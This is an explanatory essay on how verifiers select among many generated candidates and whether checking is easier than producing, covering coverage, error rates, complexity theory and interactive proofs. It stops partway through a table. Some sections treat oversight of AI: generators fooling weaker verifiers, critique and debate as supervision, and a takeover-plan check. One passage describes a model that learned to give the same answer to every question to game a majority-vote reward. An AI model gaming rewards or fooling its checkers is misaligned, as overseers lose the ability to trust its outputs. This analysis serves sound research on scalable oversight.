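# How verifiers select good outputs from many candidates, and whether a verifier must match the generator

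## Generating many candidates and choosing one

Many AI systems that solve mathematics problems, write software or prove theorems produce multiple candidate outputs for the same task, then select one to use. The generator produces the candidates, and the verifier accepts, rejects or scores them. The verifier may be an ordinary program, a trained model, a general language model instructed to assess answers, or a person.

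A language model might write 100 answers to a mathematics problem, of which five are right. The user wants one answer, so a verifier has to pick out a right one from among the wrong ones, some of which are plausible. If a verifier that is simple or needs little compute can do this, an unreliable generator becomes useful. The extra 99 answers help much less if the verifier must be as capable as the generator.

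### Generate and test before language models

Generating candidates and testing them is a method older than language models. In their *1975 ACM Turing Award Lecture* (1976), Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two of the founders of AI research, proposed that computers and minds solve problems by generating structures of symbols and modifying them until one is a solution. They called this the heuristic search hypothesis. On their account, stating a problem means specifying a test for solutions and a generator of candidates to test. Being able to recognise a solution does not mean being able to produce one directly. Any chess player can recognise checkmate, but nobody has a procedure that produces only winning moves, so players and programs generate possible moves and evaluate them with measures that are approximate and often wrong.

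Newell and Simon also showed that knowledge can move from the test into the generator. In their example, the task is to solve AX + B = CX + D for X. A crude generator produces numbers, and the test substitutes each one into the equation. A better generator makes only changes that preserve the solution and bring the equation closer to the form "X = something". It subtracts CX from both sides, subtracts B, and divides by (A − C). It reaches the solution without any wrong trials because part of the test is built into it. The more of the test a generator has built in, the fewer bad candidates the verifier has to reject.

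In 1960 the psychologist Donald T. Campbell made a related proposal, which he called "blind variation and selective retention". A thinker tries out ideas without knowing which will work, and keeps the ones that do. Campbell held that this process underlies every genuine increase in knowledge. In *Universal Selection Theory*, a chapter of his book *Without Miracles*, Gary Cziko quotes the claim but thinks it goes a little too far. A locksmith can push a blank key into a lock and cut it where the lock leaves marks, and the key will fit without any selection.

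In *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity*, Simonton (2022), the theory's best-known advocate, admits that he once wrongly equated "blind" with "random" and says that this error attracted much of the criticism. Other critics, including Robert Sternberg, argued that creative people's ideas are well directed from the start. Simonton responds by treating direction as a matter of degree, which he calculates by multiplying three numbers between 0 and 1: how readily an idea comes to mind, how useful it proves, and how well the thinker knew beforehand that it would be useful. When all three equal 1, the thinker goes straight to the solution and there is nothing to select. Selection is worthwhile when the thinker has little advance knowledge of which ideas will be useful.

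The number of trials a search needs depends on what each failed trial reveals. Cziko compares a thief guessing the PIN of a stolen bank card with a farmer looking for the best amount of fertiliser. Each wrong PIN rules out only one of 10,000 possible numbers and gives no hint about the rest, whereas the farmer can use each harvest to judge whether to try more or less fertiliser next.

The simplest way to sample many candidates from a language model is to make each attempt independently. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave a model the same prompt up to 10,000 times, and no attempt used an earlier one. This is practical because a language model's guesses are far better than blind guesses. Brown and colleagues note that AlphaCode, a system for programming contests, kept improving up to a million samples per problem.

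### Best-of-n and rejection sampling

Two procedures recur throughout the research. Best-of-n works as follows:

1. Draw n candidates from the generator, with the same prompt each time. The sampling "temperature" must be above zero, which means that the model picks its words partly at random and repeated runs differ.
2. Have the verifier give each candidate a score.
3. Keep the candidate with the highest score, and break ties at random.

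Rejection sampling needs only a yes or a no from the verifier:

1. Draw one candidate.
2. Have the verifier accept or reject it.
3. If the verifier accepts, stop and use that candidate. If it rejects, draw another.
4. Give up when the budget runs out.

Best-of-n returns an answer even when all n candidates are wrong, whereas rejection sampling can end with no answer, which is sometimes better. The number of draws rejection sampling needs also varies from problem to problem. If one candidate in 20 is correct and the verifier makes no mistakes, it takes 20 draws on average but can take many more. A common variant draws a fixed batch and picks at random among the candidates the verifier accepts. With a single generator and independent draws, this succeeds exactly as often as taking the first accepted candidate from a batch of the same size.

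### Coverage, and why it is only a ceiling

Coverage is the probability that at least one of n candidates is correct. Researchers who work on code usually call it pass@n or pass@k. Let p be the probability that a single candidate is correct. A single candidate is then wrong with probability 1 − p. If the draws are independent, all n are wrong with probability (1 − p)^n, and so

coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

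For a problem that the generator solves one time in 20, p = 0.05 and the formula gives:

| Candidates (n) | Chance that all are wrong | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 5% |
| 10 | 59.9% | 40.1% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 99.4% |

The formula applies to one problem at a time, and it overestimates coverage when p is an average over problems of unequal difficulty. Suppose a generator solves one problem 10% of the time and another never. Its average solve rate is 5%, but 100 candidates per problem give only about 50% coverage, because more sampling never solves the second problem. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta, solves problems from the mathematics benchmark MATH 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten tries per problem would give 96% coverage. The measured solve rates give 61%, because the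 model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

For this reason researchers estimate coverage problem by problem. They draw a large pool of N candidates, count the C correct ones, and work out what share of all possible sets of n candidates from the pool would contain no correct one:

pass@n = 1 − (N − C choose n) / (N choose n).

If 5 of the 100 candidates for a problem are correct, pass@10 is about 42%. Brown and colleagues average this figure over all the problems in a benchmark.

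High coverage does not guarantee a correct final answer. Iyengar writes the chance of success as the probability that a correct candidate exists multiplied by the probability that the verifier selects it if it exists. Sampling more raises only the first factor. Picking one of the 100 candidates at random gives a correct answer 5% of the time, the same as if the generator had written only one. Any improvement on that 5%, up to the 99.4% ceiling, has to come from the selection.

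Brown and colleagues drew 100 answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct for each of 128 MATH problems. At least one answer was right for 82.9% of the problems, a share known as coverage. They then tried three ways of choosing a final answer without knowing the solution. One took the most common answer, another took the answer a reward model scored highest, and the third combined the two. The best of these was right on 40.5% of the problems. This result comes from one small model and selection methods from 2024, so the gap may be a different size in current systems. Coverage is still an upper bound on how often the chosen answer can be right, and a verifier may fall well short of it.

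### Kinds of verifier

Verifiers differ mainly in what they compare a candidate with.

- An answer key holds the correct final answer, and a short program returns 1 if the candidate agrees with it and 0 if not. It requires somebody to know the answer already, which makes it suitable for training and measurement and useless for new questions.
- Program tests run a candidate program on chosen inputs and compare its behaviour with what the author of the tests expected. They cover only the cases that the author thought of.
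- A proof checker, such as the one in the proof language Lean, tests whether each step of a formally written proof follows from stated rules. It has no view on whether the theorem was worth proving.
- A reward model is a model trained to give an output a numerical score for quality or correctness, an approach that researchers were applying to mathematics word problems by 2021.
- An LLM judge is a language model with a prompt that asks it to assess another output, usually without a reference answer. In the version that Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, studied, the judge first writes out its reasoning and then ends with a verdict of "Correct" or "Incorrect".
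- A human expert reads the candidate, and may also run an experiment or look something up. Experts are slow and expensive, and for some kinds of output there is no other option.

Majority voting is a related method, but it isn't on this list because it doesn't use a verifier. It groups the candidates by final answer and picks the most common one. This works when the generator's correct answers agree and its wrong answers differ from one another, but it fails when correct answers are rare. For example, if five of 100 candidates are right and 30 share the same mistake, it picks the mistake. It also needs answers that a program can compare for equality, which rules out most essays, designs and proofs.

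Any of these signals can also be used to train the model, with the verdict on each candidate serving as a reward. Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal*, group such training with best-of-n, which they treat as a simple verifier-based method. They contrast this group with methods that train a model to imitate worked solutions without any verification signal.

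The choice of signal matters more in training than in a single round of selection, because the generator adapts to it. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) replaced the answer key with a majority vote over the model's own answers and rewarded each answer that agreed with the majority. Early on, accuracy on new problems rose about as fast as with a real answer key. On one of their training sets, it peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. The model had learned to give nearly the same final answer to every question, which earned the full reward because its answers agreed with each other.

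### True and false positives

A verifier can fail by rejecting a correct candidate or accepting an incorrect one, and a single accuracy figure doesn't distinguish between these errors. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct candidates that the verifier accepts, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of incorrect candidates that it accepts. Some researchers, including Zhou and colleagues, instead report the true negative rate, which is 1 minus the FPR.

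Here is an invented verifier at work on the 100 answers from the opening example:

| | Correct | Incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 4 | 19 | 23 |
| Rejected | 1 | 76 | 77 |
| Total | 5 | 95 | 100 |

The verifier accepts 4 of the 5 correct candidates, a TPR of 80%, and 19 of the 95 wrong ones, an FPR of 20%. It judges 80 of the 100 candidates correctly, but only 4 of the 23 it accepts are correct, about 17%, because 95 of the original 100 were wrong. A random pick from the accepted candidates is still more than three times as likely to be correct as a random pick from all 100. The rise from 5% to 17% is the generation-verification gap for this generator and verifier, which is the improvement in accuracy from using the verifier's judgments to filter or reweight the generator's output.

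Ordinary software tests can accept wrong programs and reject correct ones. Brown and colleagues ran the test suites in CodeContests, a collection of programming-contest problems, on solutions that the collection lists as correct. For 35 of the 122 problems they could check, at least one of those solutions failed. Some problems allow several valid outputs but the tests accept only one, and some test inputs break the problem's own rules.

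For a verifier that gives scores, the two rates depend on a cut-off, and a stricter cut-off generally lowers both. Best-of-n uses no cut-off, so the rates describe it only indirectly. Iyengar shows that when n is large, its success depends on how many of the candidates with the very highest scores are correct. A verifier that performs well on average can still perform poorly on those candidates.

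### What it means for a verifier to match its generator

One way a verifier can match its generator is in its ability to solve the task. Zhou and colleagues measure this by prompting the verifier to solve the same problems as the generator, sampling 64 answers to each problem, and counting the share that are correct. A verifier that gets 30% right on problems where the generator gets 60% is weaker in this sense, even if it is good at spotting errors.

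People who pay for computing often take "matching" the generator to mean having as many parameters or using as much compute per check. Larger models tend to solve more problems, though not always, and the compute a check takes depends heavily on the kind of verifier. Iyengar counts one call to an LLM judge as using as much compute as generating another candidate, and running a program's tests as using none. A verifier of equal size may therefore use half the compute budget.

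Matching can also mean having the same information about the case. The CodeContests tests contain inputs and expected outputs that the generator never sees, and a doctor who reviews a model's diagnosis may have examined the patient. But the LLM judges in Zhou and colleagues' experiments receive only the problem and the candidate answer, so they have no more information about the case than the generator did.

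An answer key cannot solve any problem and takes almost no computing, yet it sorts candidates nearly perfectly because it contains the correct answers. A verifier can therefore be less able than its generator if it has better information. The harder cases are those where nobody has a key and the verifier must work from the same facts as the generator, or from fewer. The evidence needs to show how often a verifier that is worse at the task, smaller or less well informed can pick a correct candidate when the generator has produced one, and on which kinds of task.

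## Theoretical arguments on whether checking is easier than producing

If checking an answer always took less work than finding one, a verifier with little computing power could select from the outputs of a much stronger generator on any task. Complexity theory, which studies how much computation problems require, has an exact version of the idea that checking is easier, and AI researchers have a looser one. Critics of both give examples of things that are easy to make and hard to check. In most of these arguments, a verifier "matches" its generator when it needs as much computation as the generator does. A few of the objections are instead that the verifier lacks the information to tell a good output from a bad one, however long it computes.

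### The class NP

To check a finished sudoku, a person confirms that each row, column and box contains the digits 1 to 9 and that the original clues are still in place. A puzzle with 51 empty cells has 9^51 possible fillings, nearly 5 × 10^48. Good solvers rule out almost all of them without trying them, but solving still takes more work than checking.

The gap between checking and producing is wider for factoring. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives the example of recovering two 1000-digit primes from their product. Checking a proposed answer takes a split second, but finding it is practically impossible, and internet security depends on that difference. Cook relates this to generative AI, whose unreliability matters less if solutions are far easier to verify than to generate.

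Complexity theorists ask how fast the work grows as a problem gets larger, so they consider sudokus of every size. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input, such as n² or n³. They use this to define two classes of yes-or-no questions:

- P contains the questions that an algorithm can answer in polynomial time.
- NP contains the questions for which every "yes" has a certificate that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. For the question "does this sudoku have a solution?", the certificate is a correctly filled grid.

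Every problem in P is also in NP, because a verifier can ignore the certificate and solve the problem itself. Most computer scientists believe the conjecture that P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it. If it is true, NP also contains problems that no algorithm can solve in polynomial time, even though an algorithm can check their solutions in polynomial time.

A proof that P ≠ NP would show only that some problems are hard in the worst case, and programs often solve large typical cases of such problems. Factoring might also have a fast algorithm even if P ≠ NP. Moreover, membership in NP guarantees short certificates only for "yes" answers. A filled grid shows that a sudoku has a solution, but showing that it has none means ruling out every filling, and nobody knows a short certificate that always does this. Similarly, showing that a program has no bugs means ruling out a failure on every input.

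### Wei's asymmetry of verification

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, AI researcher Jason Wei applies the idea outside complexity theory, observing that some tasks are much easier to verify than to solve. A team of engineers needs years to write the code behind a site like Instagram, but any layperson can quickly check whether the site works. Answering a question in BrowseComp, a test of web research, may require browsing hundreds of pages, but checking a proposed answer against the question's conditions is often quick.

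Wei doesn't think that checking is easier than producing for every task. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Fact-checking every statement in an essay may take longer than writing the essay. Anybody can propose the diet "Eat only bison and broccoli", but finding out whether it benefits the general population would take years.

People can also make a task easier to verify by doing some work beforehand, such as writing an answer key or good test cases. They do this work once and can then check any number of candidates.

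From these observations Wei derives "verifier's law", which makes the ease of training an AI system on a task "proportional" to the task's verifiability. He lists five properties that make a task verifiable:

1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. Many solutions can go through the check at the same time.
4. The result of the check closely tracks the quality of the solution.
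5. The check can rank solutions by how good they are, and not only pass or fail them.

Wei argues that a neural network learns most when it can make many updates and each carries a lot of information. His example is the problem of finding the smallest hexagon that holds 11 unit hexagons, which Google's AlphaEvolve system worked on by repeatedly guessing and checking.

Wei's evidence for the law is that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI systems have so far solved most of them. But he also notes that benchmarks without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. Popular benchmarks are therefore a biased sample, and success on them is evidence of progress on verifiable tasks but little evidence of how AI would do on others. Wei also doesn't measure verifiability or ease of training, so "proportional" is figurative.

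Factoring shows why the fifth property matters. It has the first four, since a computer can multiply two proposed factors almost instantly and the result is certain. But a wrong pair of factors gives little indication of where the right pair is, just as a wrong PIN gives the thief in Cziko's example little indication of the right one. A perfect verifier therefore does not make factoring easy to learn. Wei restricts his prediction to tasks that are possible to solve, and if P ≠ NP, there are easily checked problems that no system can solve efficiently.

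### The halting example

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argues in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that it is circular to cite P ≠ NP as evidence that verification is easier than generation. NP is by definition the class of problems whose solutions are easy to verify, so the conjecture supports the claim only for those problems. It can't show that a new checking task, such as reviewing a research plan, is easy.

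Wentworth then gives a task for which generation is easier. The generator must write a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops. One line that prints a word is enough. The verifier receives a program and must decide whether it halts. No algorithm can do this for every program, and a short argument shows why:

1. Suppose that a program H correctly reports, for any program, whether it halts.
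2. Write a program D that runs H on D's own code and then does the opposite of what H reports. If H reports that D halts, D loops forever. If H reports that D runs forever, D stops.
3. Whatever H reports about D is wrong, so H cannot exist.

Henry Gordon Rice showed in 1953 that the difficulty extends beyond halting to the properties of programs in general, according to *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* from CSER, a Cambridge research centre that studies existential risk. Rice's theorem covers any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack.

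Several commenters replied that the example compares unlike tasks. The generator has to produce one halting program of its choice, while the verifier has to be right about every program. The easiest programs to write are also easy to check, since any program without loops or recursive calls halts. In the discussion of P and NP, "generate" also means solving a problem that somebody else has set, but in the halting example it means choosing any instance for which the answer is "yes".

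Both meanings apply to AI systems. A model asked to prove a particular theorem has to solve the problem it is given, while a model asked to write a secure program can choose among many programs, and a reviewer has to check whichever one it chooses.

A commenter offered a better example, semiprimes, which are numbers with exactly two prime factors. Generating one is easy, since it only takes multiplying two primes. A verifier given only the product has no known quick way to confirm that it is a semiprime, because that seems to require factoring it. Unlike a program without loops, a large semiprime made from random primes is not obvious on inspection. But this is Cook's example with the roles reversed, and checking becomes easy if the generator supplies the two primes along with the product. Whether verification is easier can therefore depend on what evidence accompanies the candidate.

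The same is true of halting. A generator could add the claim "this program stops within 500 steps", and the verifier could check it by running the program for 500 steps. Another commenter proposed more generally that the verifier should reject any program whose accompanying proof is too hard to check.

### When rerunning the generator is enough

One commenter defended the complexity theorists with a short construction. P and NP are classes of decision problems, each of which can have many proof systems, or ways to present and check evidence for a "yes". Wentworth's argument fixes a single proof system, and within one system checking can indeed be harder than producing. If only the decision problem is fixed, there is always a system in which checking is no harder:

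1. Take any proof system, S1, and an algorithm, A, that finds an S1 proof whenever one exists and reports failure otherwise.
2. Define a new system, S2, in which the "proof" is an empty page.
3. To check a claim in S2, the verifier runs A on the problem. It accepts if A finds an S1 proof and rejects if A reports failure.

Checking in S2 takes no more work than generating in S1, because it consists of rerunning the generator. The commenter calls this trivial, since it only restates why every problem in P is in NP. The substantial claim is that for some problems a verifier can do far less work than rerunning the generator would take.

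The construction shows that a verifier needs at most the generator's method and computing power to check any "yes" answer the generator can establish. Wei's 900-digit sum requires this maximum, because the checker adds the numbers again.

But A must be completely reliable, and language models aren't. If a model fails to solve a problem in 10,000 attempts, a solution may still exist, and a second copy of the model may repeat the first copy's mistakes. The limit therefore does not guarantee that a model can check its own work.

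### The exchange between Wentworth and Christiano

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, wrote the longest reply to Wentworth's post. He argued that most people believe verification is easy because of everyday experience. Reviewing a paper is easier than writing one, and people can recognize a program as useful to them more easily than they can write it. These cases matter for AI because they are the ones where people want to delegate work.

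Christiano read the halting example as a point about borderline cases. Suppose the task is to make a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Anybody can make a twelve-inch pile, but judging a pile of 6.0000001 inches requires very precise instruments and an exact definition of "tall". The person who ordered the pile does not have to judge it, however, and can ask for a taller one. Similarly, someone who asked for a halting program can reject one that searches for a contradiction in arithmetic, which halts only if arithmetic is inconsistent.

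This is rejection sampling with a strict verifier. The verifier's low true positive rate matters little if the generator can easily produce a clear case. It matters more when no clear case exists, as may happen with the proof of a difficult theorem.

#### Adversaries and claims about all inputs

Wentworth answered that borderline cases are only one form of the problem. A verifier has to work on every input it might receive, and an adversary can look for inputs where the verifier fails. Asking the adversary to try again doesn't help, because the next candidate may fool both the verifier and the person who relies on it. Best-of-n selection can have a similar effect even without an adversary, because it favours candidates that the verifier overrates.

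Wentworth also thought that the everyday examples were a biased sample, because people tend to outsource work that is easy to check. He argued that reviewing papers is easier than writing them only because reviewers are allowed to miss errors. If missing one meant a death sentence, almost nobody would feel competent to review. He added that writing secure software is easier than verifying that software is secure.

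Christiano replied that if including an error were punished by death, nobody would be competent to write papers either. He accepted that checkers catch only some fraud, but thought a meaningful chance of being caught was enough for delegating work to AI. Whether it is enough depends on how much harm one missed case can do, which neither of them quantified.

#### Checking a flaw that somebody else has found

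Christiano agreed that deciding whether arbitrary software is secure is much harder than writing secure software, because a defender has to search everywhere for a weakness that an attacker may have hidden in one place. But once somebody points to the weakness, confirming it is usually easy. One AI system could therefore look for flaws in another's work, and people would only have to judge the flaws it reported. Jan Leike, also an alignment researcher, makes the same argument in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. He says people are poor at finding every bug in a large codebase, but if a model points out a possible bug, deciding whether it is real is much easier than finding it.

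Another commenter objected that confirming one reported flaw does not show that no others remain. If people fix each problem an AI system reports and then ask for the next, they still have no reason to trust the system when it reports nothing more.

The objection again concerns the difference between "yes" and "no" answers in NP. An input that makes a program fail is a certificate that the program has a bug, but there is no equally simple certificate that it has none. In critique, a second system looks for flaws, and a weaker verifier can check the ones it reports. A report of no bugs supports the conclusion that there are none only if the critic would have found and reported any bug that mattered. A later section covers experiments on whether critiques help people and weaker models.

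Another way around the problem is to restrict what the generator can submit. A commenter pointed out that most websites do not let users enter raw HTML, the code that makes up web pages, because it is hard to verify that a piece of HTML is harmless. They accept a simpler format that makes harmful content much easier to exclude.

#### Whether unseen counterexamples are evidence

Christiano asked for a program with a vulnerability that is hard to confirm even after someone has pointed it out. Wentworth replied that such cases would mostly go unnoticed, because verifying that something is a counterexample would itself be difficult. He therefore considered the lack of known cases very weak evidence that they were rare. He suggested looking at contests for deliberately obscure C programs. He also thought the unreliability of jury trials suggested that ordinary people often cannot recognise a flaw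 in an argument when a lawyer points it out.

Christiano thought the question could be tested. He reasoned that if confirming a flaw can be impossibly hard, there should also be flaws that take an hour, ten hours or a hundred hours to confirm, and researchers can look for these or try to construct them. In software, they can also settle disputes by demonstration. If someone's explanation of a vulnerability convinces nobody, they can attack the system to show that the vulnerability is real. Christiano had also looked at results from the Underhanded C contest, in which people write programs that appear innocent but misbehave, and found that laypeople could recognise an attack fairly quickly once someone had pointed it out.

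The contest results are the most direct evidence in the exchange, but they come from one reader's impression of programs that people wrote for a competition. We can infer little from them about a large codebase written by a system more capable than its reviewers. The jury example is weaker still. As another commenter noted, juries may be unreliable because courts explain the criteria badly or jurors ignore them, and neither reason involves how hard an argument is to verify.

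Christiano's test can be used where evidence outside the argument can show who is right, as an attack does for software. Wentworth's point about unseen counterexamples is harder to answer where no such evidence is available, as in parts of philosophy or long-term forecasting.

One commenter proposed splitting the dispute into two claims: doing something for all inputs is harder than doing it for one, and finding a noteworthy example is harder than confirming that it is one. Both can be true, but they matter in different situations. Rejecting a bad candidate may take only one confirmed flaw, whereas accepting a candidate as safe requires a claim about everything it might do.

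### Goals that nobody has written down

Complexity theory assumes that the problem has been stated exactly. Wentworth thinks most real problems do not meet this condition. In the comments on a later post, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, he gives the example of shopping for a refrigerator. He wants the one that is best by his own long-term values. To place this problem in NP, he would need a formal test that a refrigerator passes only if it is the best choice, and he has no idea how to write one. Even a perfect simulation of him would not be enough, because neither what he says he wants nor what he chooses is identical to what he values in the long run.

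A mathematical proof would not help either. If an AI system produced a proof that one refrigerator was best, a proof checker could confirm that each step followed from the assumptions, but Wentworth would still have to judge whether the assumptions matched his values. He does not understand his values well enough to do that.

His other examples show different obstacles:

- A hundred workers each make one part of a product that fails if any part is wrong. The product fails, and a worker cannot tell whether his own part was to blame. Finding out would be a large and expensive project.
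- A biology paper claims that a certain protein plays a role in inflammation during skull surgery. A reader can look for signs of bad statistics or invented data, but the paper alone does not contain enough information to show whether the result is right.
- A contractor delivers a large piece of software. Tools exist that can prove a program meets a formal specification, but writing the specification may take as much work as writing the program.

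For the worker and the biology paper, a verifier with unlimited computing power would still lack the facts and would need an experiment or an inspection to get them. The contractor's client could in principle write down what the software should do, so the obstacle there is the effort of writing it.

A commenter objected that choosing a refrigerator is not a hard problem in the complexity theorist's sense, because it isn't a formal problem. If the shopper could write a fast function to score each refrigerator, the problem would be easy, because they could score them all and take the best. This objection narrows Wentworth's conclusion but doesn't refute it. The example isn't evidence about how much computation checking needs, but it shows why results about computation may not apply to choices like this one.

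In the post itself, Wentworth extends the argument to ordinary purchases. He expects that if he researched any object in his house in depth, he would usually find flaws he had not noticed and would have paid to avoid. Manufacturers have little reason to fix defects that buyers don't notice. He expects AI safety work delegated to AI systems to go wrong in the same way. Wentworth understands Christiano to think that verifying solutions is generally easy, and he traces most of their disagreements about AI to this point.

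Another commenter thought that this misstated the opposing view. He read Christiano and those who agree with him as claiming only that judging something is often easier than making something equally complex. A shopper who can't find every defect in a refrigerator may still choose one far better than he could build. The commenter also found that when he learned more about popular products, he mostly discovered good features he hadn't known about.

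Wentworth says that his claim about household goods is testable but that testing it would be costly, and he reports no test. Even if he is right, that would show only that buyers verify badly, not that they would do better by making the goods themselves. But the absolute quality of verification also matters for selecting among many candidates, because a shopper who cannot notice a defect is no more likely to avoid it when choosing from a thousand refrigerators.

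### Interactive proofs

In 1985 Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff described proofs in which the verifier can ask questions, instead of having to judge a candidate and any accompanying evidence alone. A prover with unlimited computing power claims that a statement is true. The verifier must work in polynomial time, but it can choose its questions at random. The protocol must allow an honest prover to convince the verifier of a true statement, while no strategy may give a prover more than a small probability of convincing it of a false one.

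In a familiar example, a colour-blind person has two balls that look identical to him, and a friend claims that one is red and the other green. The colour-blind person hides the balls behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. If the balls are the same colour, the friend can only guess, and the chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is about one in a million. The colour-blind person can therefore test a claim about colours he cannot see.

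The same principle works for calculations far too long for the verifier to carry out. In 1990 Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan published a protocol for checking how many ways a logical formula can be made true. A formula with 100 true-or-false variables has about 1.3 × 10^30 combinations to consider.

For example, the formula "x or y" is true for three of the four combinations of truth values. Suppose a dishonest prover claims it is true for all four.

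1. The verifier rewrites the formula as g(x, y) = x + y − xy. This equals 1 when the formula is true and 0 when it is false, so adding up g over the four combinations gives the count. The verifier can also put other numbers into g. It does all its arithmetic modulo 101, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 101.
2. It asks the prover for the sum g(x, 0) + g(x, 1), written as an expression in x. The true expression is x + 1. Its values at x = 0 and x = 1 are 1 and 2, which add up to 3. To support the claim of 4, the prover has to send a false expression, such as 2x + 1, whose values are 1 and 3.
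3. The verifier picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 37, and puts it in place of x. The false expression gives 75 and the true one gives 38. The prover must now defend the claim that g(37, 0) + g(37, 1) = 75, which is also false.
4. The verifier asks for g(37, y) as an expression in y. The true expression is 37 − 36y, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 38. To reach 75, the prover has to send another false expression, such as 37 + y.
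5. The verifier picks another random number, say 5, and calculates g(37, 5) for itself. The result is −143, which is 59 modulo 101. The prover's expression gives 42, so the verifier rejects the claim.

The protocol catches the lie because two different straight lines meet at no more than one point, so a false expression agrees with the true one for at most one of the 101 numbers the verifier might pick. Over both rounds, the prover's chance of escaping detection is at most about 2%, and a larger prime can make it arbitrarily small. A formula with 100 variables takes 100 rounds, and the verifier doesn't have to check all 10^30 combinations.

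This protocol can check some claims about all inputs. If a formula describes the inputs that make a circuit fail, "no input makes it fail" means the number of inputs satisfying the formula is zero. Adi Shamir soon extended the method to every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. He showed that interactive proofs exist for exactly these problems, a result known as IP = PSPACE. PSPACE contains all of NP, and researchers widely believe it is much larger. PSPACE does not include the problem of deciding whether an arbitrary program halts.

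The guarantee holds against any dishonest strategy, so it answers Wentworth's worry about adversaries wherever the protocol applies. But the protocol applies only to formal claims. In the last step, the verifier could calculate g(37, 5) itself because it had the exact formula. It could not do this for "this refrigerator is best for me" or "this research plan is sound". One commenter under Wentworth's first post suggested that checking whether some actions are the first half of a plan to take over the world might resemble a PSPACE problem. The protocol would help only if someone could first state that question formally.

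The prover must also answer each question, and must not know the random numbers before committing to its expressions. If it could predict 37, it could send a false expression that gives the right value at 37. An honest prover also needs enormous computing power, since with 100 variables the obvious way to compute its first message is to add up all 10^30 combinations. Proposals for AI debate, in which AI systems argue before a weaker judge, borrow from this theory, but these debates are usually in ordinary language, where the mathematical guarantee doesn't hold.

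### What each argument assumes

The arguments conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because they begin from different assumptions about the task and about what the generator hands over.

| Argument | Premises |
|---|---|
| P ≠ NP shows that checking is easier | The conjecture is true, the problem is a hard one in NP, and the generator supplies the certificate |
| Wei's verifier's law | People agree on what is good, and a fast, accurate check exists or somebody can build one beforehand |
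| Halting and semiprimes | The generator chooses its own instance and supplies no evidence, while the verifier must judge whatever it receives |
| Rerunning the generator | The verifier has as much computing power as the generator, and the generator's method is reliable |
| Christiano's case for delegation | The verifier may reject unclear work, some missed flaws are tolerable, and a critic finds and reports the serious ones |
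| Wentworth's refrigerator | Nobody can state exactly what a good output is |
| Interactive proofs | The claim is formal, the prover is powerful enough and has to answer, and it cannot predict the questions |

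## How accurate a verifier has to be

Complexity theory mostly deals with verifiers that make no mistakes, or almost none. Most verifiers of AI outputs do make mistakes, and how many a user can tolerate depends on how rare correct candidates are.

### Bayes' rule for an accepted candidate

Let p again be the share of candidates that are correct. Of all candidates, a share p·TPR is correct and accepted, and a share (1 − p)·FPR is wrong and accepted. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that an accepted candidate is correct:

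accuracy of accepted candidates = p·TPR / (p·TPR + (1 − p)·FPR).

Suppose p = 0.01 and TPR = 0.9. Among 10,000 candidates, 100 are correct, and the verifier accepts 90 of them. If the FPR is 0.05, it also accepts 495 of the 9,900 wrong ones, so about 15% of the 585 accepted candidates are correct. If the FPR is 0.001, it accepts about ten wrong ones, and about 90% of the accepted candidates are correct.

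The TPR matters much less here. Increasing it from 0.9 to 1 while the FPR stays at 0.05 raises accuracy only from 15% to 17%.

The rule is simpler in odds, meaning the number of correct candidates for each wrong one:

odds after acceptance = p / (1 − p) × TPR / FPR.

The generator determines the starting odds that an output is correct, p / (1 − p), and the verifier multiplies them by TPR/FPR. At p = 0.01, the starting odds are 1 to 99. For 90% of accepted outputs to be correct, the odds must reach 9 to 1, so TPR/FPR must be 9 × 99 = 891. The table gives the ratio for other cases.

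| Share of candidates that are correct | Ratio needed for 50% accuracy | For 90% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 9 | 99 |
| 10% | 9 | 81 | 891 |
| 1% | 99 | 891 | 9,801 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 8,991 | 98,901 |

A verifier that accepts 99% of correct candidates and 1% of wrong ones has a ratio of 99 between the two rates. If only 1% of candidates are correct (p = 0.01), half of those it accepts are wrong.

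How accurate a verifier has to be depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. *Inference Scaling FLaws* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) counts a correct accepted program as a gain of 1, a wrong one as a loss of c, and no answer as 0. On this scale, accepting a candidate is better than giving no answer only if the odds that it is correct exceed c to 1. If a hidden bug does four times as much harm as a working program does good, the candidate must have a more than 80% chance of being correct.

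### Why more sampling cannot lift the ceiling

Drawing more candidates gives the verifier more correct ones to accept, but also proportionally more wrong ones. If the verifier only accepts or rejects, its output gives the user no way to choose among the candidates it accepts. The chosen answer can therefore be right no more often than the accuracy given by Bayes' rule.

Iyengar gives an exact formula for how success approaches this ceiling. Let s be the probability that the verifier accepts a single candidate. If the user draws n candidates and picks at random among the accepted ones, the chance of ending with a correct answer is

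ceiling × (1 − (1 − s)^n).

The expression in brackets is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one candidate. For p = 0.01 and TPR = 0.9, this gives:

| Candidates (n) | Coverage | Success with FPR = 0.05 | Success with FPR = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 7.0% | 8.6% |
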